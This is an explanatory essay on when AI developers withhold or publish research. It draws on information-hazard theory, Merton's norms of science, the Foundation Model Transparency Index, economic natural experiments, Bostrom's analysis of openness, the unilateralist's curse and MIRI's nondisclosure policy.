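# Secrecy and disclosure of research in AI development: when concealment is justified

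## What AI developers withhold, and how the practice changed

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of them withhold some of what they know about their systems. Withholding means not publishing something, whatever the reason. Developers cite safety, security and commercial reasons, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about which of these justify withholding.

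The safety reason concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Accurate instructions for making a disease more contagious would pose such a risk. Much AI research is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it. The commercial reason is tied to trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner keeps it secret. Publication ends that protection, so companies have a reason to withhold even findings that could hurt nobody.

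### What a developer can keep back, and from whom

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may still withhold the training methods, meaning the data, how staff filtered it, and the computing power used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analyzed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

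Developers also measure what a model can do, including what harm it could help with, and usually publish the results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies the release. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published it. Developers can withhold scientific results as well. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the laboratory was holding papers back for strategic advantage. Developers may now be withholding mathematical proofs written by their unreleased models, too. Outsiders hear about break-ins, misuse by customers and models that do damage during a test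 only if the developer, a victim or an employee discloses these incidents.

Each of these things can be secret from one audience and familiar to another. In June 2026 the public could not use the full version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had nonetheless been testing it, and the chair of a House committee had seen private demonstrations, as Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reported. A company's own staff can find themselves shut out. That same month the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, and the order, Sherwood News notes, covered some Anthropic employees. (The company switched the models off for everyone.)

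Employment contracts may stop staff from speaking freely about what they know. In late 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause that bars them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the lifelong part for new hires, but it did not change existing contracts.

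Rivals may be the hardest group to keep research from, because people change employers. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, asked people at top laboratories how secrecy affects progress. A common answer was that talent moves between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. If they are right, withholding research keeps it from universities and the public for longer than from the competitors it is meant to keep out.

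### Acknowledged and unacknowledged withholding

A developer acknowledges withholding when it says openly that it is keeping something back and explains why. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic warned that its Mythos model had rapidly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and therefore restricted the full version to a small group of trusted partners. Because Anthropic disclosed this decision, outsiders could dispute it.

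Withholding is unacknowledged when the developer also hides that there is anything to withhold. The most likely example comes from the same Financial Times report on DeepMind, where researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and also work that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's. Nobody has confirmed this independently, and such claims are hard to check because outsiders cannot see that a paper is missing.

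A false statement differs from both kinds of withholding because someone asserts what they believe to be untrue. But suppose a laboratory runs twenty comparisons and publishes only the twelve that its own model wins. Every number is correct, yet a reader who takes the twelve for the whole will believe something false. Hidden silence is therefore harder to defend than open silence, at least where readers rely on the record being complete. Google's "forthcoming" falls somewhere in between, since readers learned that test results existed but not why Google withheld them.

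### Merton's norms and the open preprint

People who object to withholding research usually appeal, knowingly or not, to an account of science that the American sociologist Robert Merton gave in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Merton described four norms that he took to make up the ethos of science. Two of these are universalism, which means that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and disinterestedness, which means that institutions should keep profit and ideology from distorting results.

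The other two norms matter most here. Merton called common ownership of results "communism", though many scientists now prefer "communalism". *Normative Structure of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) quotes his statement that findings are "a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community". A discoverer gets recognition, perhaps a law or an equation named after them, but does not own the discovery. The teaching text *Mertonian Norms and Counter-Norms* calls secrecy the antithesis of this norm. Organised scepticism requires scientists to scrutinise claims before accepting them, and to accept nothing on authority alone. It depends on common ownership because scientists cannot check results they cannot see.

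These are ideals, and critics later proposed "counter-norms" to describe how scientists actually behave. Machine learning nevertheless came close to the ideals for a while. Its researchers posted their papers as preprints, which anyone could read online for free without waiting for a journal. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil-society groups together to develop norms for the field, counts the move to the preprint server arXiv as one of the community's major successes, achieved despite considerable pressure to publish in closed journals. It says the field gained feedback, error correction, reproducible experiments, and a way in for newcomers.

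Openness also served companies' own interests. Academic careers depend on publication, so the freedom to publish helped companies recruit talented people, and a company that gave its software away could gain a lead in the market when others built on it. The community was also small. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told Albergotti that only a few dozen researchers had been working on AI "properly" and that they all knew each other. Google developed the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, in this period but was late to make money from it.

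### From open papers to restricted models

AI research was almost completely open until 2019. That year, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) described norms of open sharing that were still strong, but also growing concern about misuse. OpenAI had just published its paper on the language model GPT-2 without releasing the full trained weights. In 2023, the withholding extended to the contents of papers, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data.

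Google DeepMind's tighter limits on publication in 2025 attracted particular notice because the laboratory had published so much. Sifted cites an estimate that it was responsible for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and they most affected work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal valuable techniques. Some papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind replied at the time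 that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research ecosystem. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some things could no longer be shared as openly, which he said was a shame but understandable.

It is hard to tell whether the rules drove researchers away. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, showing that DeepMind hired about twelve research and advanced-engineering staff for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff told Nolan of other factors in the same period, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic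 before their stock-market listings.

In 2026 developers also kept some of their strongest models from the general public, as OpenAI had done with the full GPT-2 in 2019. Sometimes the government made the decision. Hashim reports that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after that. Later in the year OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The strongest systems may thus spend weeks or months inside a company or with a few chosen partners, while the public may know little about them beyond what employees let slip.

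### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the fullest measurement of what AI developers disclose and withhold. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on large amounts of data, that others can build products on.) According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team wanted to see whether the industry as a whole, and each developer, becomes more or less transparent over time.

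The index scores companies on what they have disclosed about their flagship models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. In the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size and its tested capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage figures to incident reporting. Two members of the team score each indicator separately, and the companies can then contest the result.

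| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources, which the team searched |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Reports from 7 companies; the team's own search for 6 |

The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

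The rise and fall in the averages partly reflect changes in how the index was compiled and which companies it scored. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team kept the old indicators but invited companies to write reports, and much of the improvement came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. For 2025, the team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept 9 unchanged, and it made several indicators stricter. Of the 23 companies it contacted, 7 agreed to send a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Four companies entered for the first time with low scores (DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the drop would be roughly half as large.

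Still, some of the drop is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, gave figures for training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Comparisons within a single edition are more reliable, and they show a pattern in what companies withhold. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Six companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of capability, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. A plausible explanation from Wan and colleagues is that good capability results help to sell a product, while risk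 results could bring lawsuits. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators, so they apparently saw little danger in this disclosure.

High-profile open-weight developers also do poorly, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all in the bottom half. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, but doing so reveals little about how the company made it.

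The index has several limitations, whichever year is used. Disclosing the water used in a training run earns as much credit as evaluating risks before release. The team scores what a company discloses without considering whether it had a good reason to withhold the rest. The team also scores only flagship models already on the market, which excludes models that exist only inside a company.

### Four views

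AI researchers disagreed over these questions early on. In March 2019, weeks after the GPT-2 decision, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough, for instance in video synthesis or the automated detection of software vulnerabilities. The hosts surveyed participants afterwards. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report the answers of 20 AI researchers, a sample they call "unscientific".

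Twenty people at a dinner divided into sizeable groups over how openly to publish AI research. One group held that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, another thought that a review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. The sample was too small to show how common each view was in the field. The guests did agree that if the community was going to restrict openness, it should do so by common rules rather than leave each organisation to design its own.

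That survey already included three of the four views that divide the field today: publish by default, withhold what is dangerous, and disclose only to some people. It did not include the fourth, which is to withhold research to keep a lead. But the Partnership on AI foresaw this practice in a list of things that could go wrong with publication norms, which described a company that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

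## The case for open publication

Advocates of open publication think an AI developer should publish its research unless it can give a good reason not to. They argue that knowledge needs outside criticism, that later research builds on earlier research, that safety researchers need material to study, and that secrecy concentrates power.

### Criticism by outsiders

Merton described scepticism as a norm that scientists follow. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill tried to explain why knowledge depends on it. He argued that anyone who suppresses an opinion assumes that he cannot be wrong. If the opinion is true, people lose a chance to correct themselves. If it is partly true, they lose the part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold their own view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Mill concluded that we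 may rely on a belief only if others have been free to attack it.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper imagined that Robinson Crusoe had built laboratories on his island and written papers that happened to match the results of scientists elsewhere. Popper argued that this would not be science, because Crusoe had nobody to check his results or correct the prejudices he did not know he had. On this view, objectivity comes from many people criticising each other, and no individual can achieve it just by being careful.

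Applied to AI, the argument has three premises. Developers make mistakes that they cannot see, people with other assumptions and interests will find more of them, and those people need the data and methods as well as the conclusions. A large company can set one team to criticise another, but its teams share an employer and often a financial stake in the answer. The argument is therefore strongest on questions where the whole company would prefer one result.

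Mill's part of the argument needs some adjustment because he was writing against coercion, and a company that keeps its own research private silences nobody. Its critics are still free to call a model unsafe, though they may have no way of showing it. Mill also accepted that circumstances can make an opinion dangerous. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His defence of opinions does not obviously extend to instructions for causing harm.

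### Building on earlier work

Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that this is true of software and algorithms, and that secrecy also makes researchers at different organisations repeat each other's work. An old reply from economists, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, is that a firm that cannot profit from its ideas will spend less on developing them.

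Natural experiments offer some evidence on who is right. When an outside event restricts some research and frees other research, economists can compare what happens to each.

The race to sequence the human genome was one such event. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put the genes it sequenced in the public domain. Celera, a private firm, began sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it disclosed an incomplete draft. For up to two years afterwards, Celera used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control of each gene once the public project had also sequenced it.

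Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's contractual control of genes reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. She followed 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists produced an average of 1.2 publications on each Celera gene, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, so Williams also compared each gene with itself before and after Celera lost control of it. She then compared 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with 635 that became free in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar attention beforehand, but knowledge of the second stayed behind, consistent with a permanent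 loss of one year of research.

Williams did not calculate whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit the firm's arrival with speeding up the public project, and the prospect of controlling the data may be what attracted Celera.

In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms for academics to use Cre-lox and Onco, two mouse-engineering techniques controlled by DuPont. Researchers had needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. Afterwards, according to the American Economic Association, they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to particular scientific papers and compared the change in follow-on research for mice covered by the agreements with the change for other engineered mice. According to Williams, an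 earlier version of the study estimated the increase in citations at 20 to 40%.

New researchers entered the field, and the research went in more varied directions. This favours publication over sharing on request, since a developer cannot easily invite people who do not yet know they are interested. Murray and colleagues also found that freer access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. That counts against Schumpeter's worry that a line of research pays only when someone completes the applied stage. Aghion (2016) calls this worry the "appropriability view" in *Économie de la science*.

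Celera and DuPont restricted the use of things that others could already see or read about, but during the Second World War the US Patent Office kept inventions themselves secret. From July 1940 it could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked prison. It issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, and cancelled nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945. Secrecy could thus last anywhere from five years for an invention from 1940 to a few months for one from 1945.

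In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He identified 8,475 secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979, and compared them with other patents of the same type and year. Across the whole sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention. But among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The gap appeared in patents filed three to four years later and then faded, which Gross interprets as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, after which the field recovered. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may explain why Gross found no effect for them.

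The secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. For every ten percentage points of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field that were ordered secret, the firm's chance of patenting anything in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 2.7 percentage points. Among firms without government contracts, it fell by about 4 points.

Gross also found that the secrecy worked, which advocates of openness have to take into account. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were rare in other patents and in books until 1945, when their use jumped.

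### From genes and patents to AI

In the mouse and patent studies, restrictions most affected newcomers and firms without close ties to the government. The equivalents in AI would be universities and small companies, which can seldom hire a rival's researchers to learn what it knows. The gene study suggests that even a short restriction can do lasting harm. If AI research worked the same way, Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers would leave outsiders about six months behind on those subjects permanently. That assumption is doubtful, because AI researchers may rediscover a method within months or take it with them to a new job.

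Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI. The gene and mouse studies are about licences, so they are more relevant to open-weight models with restrictive terms than to unpublished papers. The firms Gross studied could neither patent their inventions nor sell them openly, which gave them a reason to leave the field, but an AI company that withholds a training method keeps using it and selling the resulting model. Cheaper access did not stop scientists from making new mice, but a mouse costs far less than a frontier model, so Schumpeter's worry may apply more strongly to AI.

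The biggest difference is that all three studies treat more follow-on work as good. Almost everyone benefits from another diagnostic test, but people disagree about whether everyone benefits from a more capable AI system. Someone who fears such systems might welcome a 25% reduction in the work that leads to them.

### Safety research outside the companies

Advocates of publication answer that it helps safety research in particular. Outsiders cannot look for faults in a model they cannot examine, or test a safeguard that nobody has described to them. Bostrom objected that secrecy also prevents outsiders from making AI more powerful, so openness might speed up that work as well as safety research.

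Bostrom nevertheless thought that safety might gain more from openness than capability would, partly because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily. If a company overrates its model's abilities, staff find out when the model fails at its tasks. If it overrates the model's safety, it may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders who do not share the company's optimism are therefore most useful on safety. Bostrom suggested a comparison with the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers argued with epidemiologists from a neighbouring field.

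Incentives also favor openness. A company profits from a more capable model, whereas everyone benefits from safety, so outsiders should be relatively more willing to work on safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that far more companies published capability tests than reported risk evaluations at release, which is consistent with this account. Bostrom admitted that the argument reverses for an exceptionally altruistic developer, since openness would then bring in less conscientious people. He also warned that most groups will believe they are exceptionally altruistic, whether or not they are.

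All this supports something less than full publication. A researcher looking for dangerous behaviour needs to use the model, and perhaps to inspect its weights, but often doesn't need to know how it was made.

### Concentrated power

Secrecy about how to build the most capable AI might give the people who hold that knowledge an advantage large enough to free them from the usual checks. Competitors could not catch up, and voters and legislators would not know what there was to control. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI (AI with general abilities like a human's) and to determine its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for OpenAI's founding when he said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

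Bostrom agreed that openness makes it harder for one developer to monopolise AI. He illustrated part of the reason with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Within *y* years, a researcher working alone has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share their work has a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all *k* with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

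For example, suppose *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members. If one idea is missing, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If three are missing, it is about 290 times as likely. If developers keep their work secret, each must find every idea for itself, which strongly favours the largest. When developers publish, fewer ideas remain to be found and small groups have a better chance.

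Publication does not necessarily spread power evenly. Once everybody has the algorithms, whoever has the most computing power has the advantage, and that will largely be those who are already rich or govern a state. If ideas are scarcer than computers, a small group could combine the published ideas with the last one needed and control the result, contrary to what Musk intended. Few organisations can afford to train the largest models today, so published methods may help other large companies and governments more than the public.

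Openness about what a developer has built and plans to do may be a better check on power. A legislature can act on that information without seeing any code. Bostrom thought this openness might even make governments more likely to nationalise leading AI projects, because they would know when and where to step in.

### Bostrom's forms of openness

For this reason, Bostrom's verdict on openness depended on what a developer would be open about and whether the effects would come soon or only as AI approached or passed human ability.

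| What the developer shares | Bostrom's judgement | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the short run, possibly harmful in the long run | Useful methods spread cheaply, but rivals draw level |
| Data | Much the same as code and science | Users' privacy can also be at stake |
| Safety techniques | "Unambiguously good", if they do not reveal too much else | More people can use and improve them |
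| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competition may intensify |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project |

Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness is desirable in the short run, because it lets more people use existing methods at little cost. He allowed exceptions, such as code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the medium term, because a laboratory that chooses to share its basic research probably speeds up progress, but a rule forcing every company to share might reduce investment.

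His doubts about code and science concern the long run. If all developers have the same methods, the leader cannot slow down without losing its lead. If making an advanced system safe takes six months after everything else is ready, a careful developer that spends those months on safety may be overtaken by a careless one. How much this matters depends partly on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain from faster progress, since almost 1% of them die each year, but someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe.

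Sharing safety techniques largely avoids this trade-off. A rival that learns how to control its own system becomes less dangerous, which benefits everyone, including the developer that published the technique. Learning how capable the leader's system is, however, may make a rival hurry. In one simple model that Bostrom cites, this happens on average even if the information doesn't help the rival build AI. He therefore had to weigh this risk of openness about capabilities against the benefits of better planning and public oversight. He found no comparable risk in openness about safety.

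But his condition that safety research should not reveal too much else is hard to meet. Researchers developed training on human preferences partly as safety work, and companies then used it to make chatbots that people would pay for. A company can cite such overlap to justify withholding research that it wants to keep secret for commercial reasons.

Bostrom also considered a developer that publishes while advanced AI is still distant and stops later. OpenAI has roughly followed this course. It was founded with a commitment to openness, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld technical details. Bostrom had already warned that if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

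### Average benefits and catastrophic results

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI lists both openness and prudence among its principles, and Whittlestone and Ovadya examined how people's beliefs and values affect the way they resolve the tension between the two. A prudent critic can accept everything above and still object that the benefits of publication accumulate over thousands of papers, whereas a single paper might do irreparable harm. Bostrom himself imagined an organism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. If many people could make it, somebody would eventually release it.

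The natural experiments cannot refute this objection. Gross excluded the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government treated them differently and kept them secret after the war. His estimates therefore omit the inventions for which secrecy was perhaps most justified.

Defenders of publication can allow an exception for such cases. But they argue that rules made for the atomic bomb rarely stay limited to it, and the rest of the wartime programme gives this argument some support. One reviewer described using two criteria, whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. Neither criterion accounts for the drawbacks of secrecy, and in a total war many inventions will meet both. Secrecy orders extended to synthetic rubber and fuel production. In the broad category that included radar, they covered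 nearly one in every three or four patents between 1942 and 1944.

Secrecy was also easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office released it. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. That is understandable, since an official might be blamed for a leak but not for an invention that secrecy kept someone else from making. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", which would have broadened their purpose from preventing military danger to preserving commercial advantage.

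Yet the same history shows that governments can narrow such rules. Gross found that the wartime administrators were generally careful, and almost all of one agency's 1,700 orders had been lifted by September 1945. In 1951 Congress limited orders to a year at a time, though agencies could renew them, and gave inventors a right of appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. The reply is therefore a good argument against open-ended discretion, but a weaker one against a narrow rule with an expiry date and an appeal. DeepMind's embargo expires after six months, but its outright refusals to publish have no expiry date, and outsiders cannot appeal either.

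## The case for withholding dangerous research

People who favour withholding dangerous research can accept that openness is usually best. They argue that a few results could do so much harm that a developer should withhold them, however much science loses. The difficulty is recognising those results in time and deciding whose judgement to trust.

### Four kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm and sorts them partly by what spreads. Four of its classes matter most for research, and the example of a family that keeps its biscuits in a locked cupboard can illustrate all four.

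A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the combination of a padlock or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, a child who hears that the cupboard door lifts off its hinges can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to something that anyone could have noticed, as parents do when they announce a new rule about the top shelf. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. If an older cousin helps himself to food before dinner, the younger children may start doing the same, even though he has told them nothing. Bostrom's examples of template hazards are bad role models and the working methods of a successful firm, which a competitor can imitate.

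In AI, a model's weights are data in this sense, while the discovery that a certain kind of training produces a certain skill is an idea. The difference affects how open a developer can be about what it withholds. A company that says it has dangerous weights and will not share them reveals little. Ideas are harder to protect, because merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, and physicists already had this worry about fission in 1939. When Anthropic explained why it was restricting its Mythos model, it also told every rival and hostile government that a language model could find thousands of software flaws. People who maintain software needed that warning, so Anthropic may well have been right to give it. But if the dangerous part of a discovery is the idea itself, a developer cannot say what it is withholding without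 revealing it. Safety is then a reason to withhold the idea without acknowledging it, which is the kind of secrecy outsiders are least able to check.

Secrecy can also attract the attention it is supposed to avoid. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

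Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large and ignorance has dangers of its own. Someone who worries about a line of research can also do less of it without keeping anything secret. He warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. If society does start to choose which fields to promote, he thought outsiders should take part, since scholars will nearly always favour their own field. His classes of hazard give developers terms for describing a danger, but he deliberately left open how common or serious such dangers are.

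### The argument for waiting

A developer that cannot tell whether a result is dangerous has a reason to wait. It can still publish later, when it will probably know more, but it cannot recall a result it has already published. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this as one reason the nonprofit kept research private.

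Suppose a research result has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *H* be the harm it would then do, and *D* the loss from publishing a safe result late. If waiting will settle whether the result is dangerous, it prevents an expected harm of *pH* and causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, so it is better to wait when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. For a result with a 1% chance of being dangerous, the harm has to be more than 99 times as large as the loss from delay. Most papers on language models fall far short of this condition, but a method that might help someone start a pandemic easily meets it, which is one reason the dispute over influenza experiments became so heated.

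One limit of the argument, even where the stakes are high, is that the developer has to learn something from the delay, which it won't if it shelves the paper and never studies the risk. If the delay would reveal a real danger only half the time, the harm must be at least 198 times as large as the loss from delay to justify waiting.

Delay can also do more damage than its supporters assume. Soares conceded that the later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone else would be to waste effort rediscovering it. Research that starts late may never catch up, as seems to have happened with the genes that Celera controlled for an extra year. Delaying safety research could allow accidents that an earlier paper would have prevented, so *D* may be large in the cases where a developer feels most inclined to be careful.

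A developer that can publish later may never do so, just as American officials tended to leave wartime secrecy orders in place. The argument for waiting therefore supports indefinite secrecy much less than it supports a delay with a review date and a specific question to answer in the meantime.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers often have the same result, though the discussion so far has assumed that only one does. Laboratories with similar staff and computers tend to make similar discoveries, and each can publish without asking the others.

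Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when several laboratories can each publish a potentially dangerous result, publication will happen too often even if every laboratory cares only about the common good. The laboratories will estimate the harm differently, and the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to publish. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins from a similar effect at auctions, which economists call the winner's curse. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

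Suppose a result is harmful, and each of *n* groups independently has a 0.1 probability of misjudging it as safe and publishing it. The chance that every group judges correctly is 0.9^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10% for one group, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The risk rises because more groups could make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before. To keep the overall risk at 10% with ten groups, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

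Real groups are not independent. If they read the same papers and share blind spots, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the true figure for ten groups will be somewhere between 10% and 65%. The calculation also leaves out self-interest. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery, or a company that wants to sell it, has a further reason to decide it is safe.

The unilateralist's curse also arises outside AI. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. The entry recommends that group members talk to each other before acting, adopt a procedure for deciding together, or defer to what the others believe.

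The case for deferring to other groups is stronger than a confident researcher might expect. Suppose five groups are each right nine times out of ten about whether a result is harmful, and the result seemed equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone studied it. If one group judges it safe and the other four judge it harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. This reasoning underlies the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues proposed, which would discourage anyone from acting alone. A group that cannot consult the others may still learn something from their silence, although the others may simply not have made the discovery.

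The groups could also vote, or let a shared reviewer decide for all. The table compares how likely each kind of mistake is when five groups hold the same result and everyone, including the reviewer, is independently wrong one time in ten.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a harmless result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A shared reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
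| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any group may block publication | 0.001% | 41% |

Voting works best under these assumptions, but it requires the groups to show each other a result that may be dangerous and, if they are competitors, valuable. A shared reviewer lets them keep their work from one another, and the risk stays at 10% no matter how many groups there are. Giving every group a veto reverses the curse, because the most nervous group then decides for all of them. These figures give some support to the guests at the 2019 dinner on publication norms, who wanted any restrictions to follow common rules.

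Conformity has a poor historical record, however. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded this. When they tested their principle of conformity against past cases, they could not show that it would have improved matters.

A rule of deference is especially likely to suppress warnings. An engineer who believes that her company's model is dangerous, while her colleagues believe it is fine, acts alone if she says so in public. Under the rule she should keep quiet, and the odds of 729 to 1 seem to support this. But those odds apply only if everyone has equally good evidence and no stake in the answer. She may have seen a test that her colleagues have not, and they may own shares in the company. Supporters of deference can reply that it should cover methods and weights but leave people free to give warnings. That answer is reasonable in most cases,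 since a warning seldom has to include either. It is less satisfactory when the warning would itself be an idea hazard.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI acted on the safety case in November 2018, when it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly, and the policy as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research.

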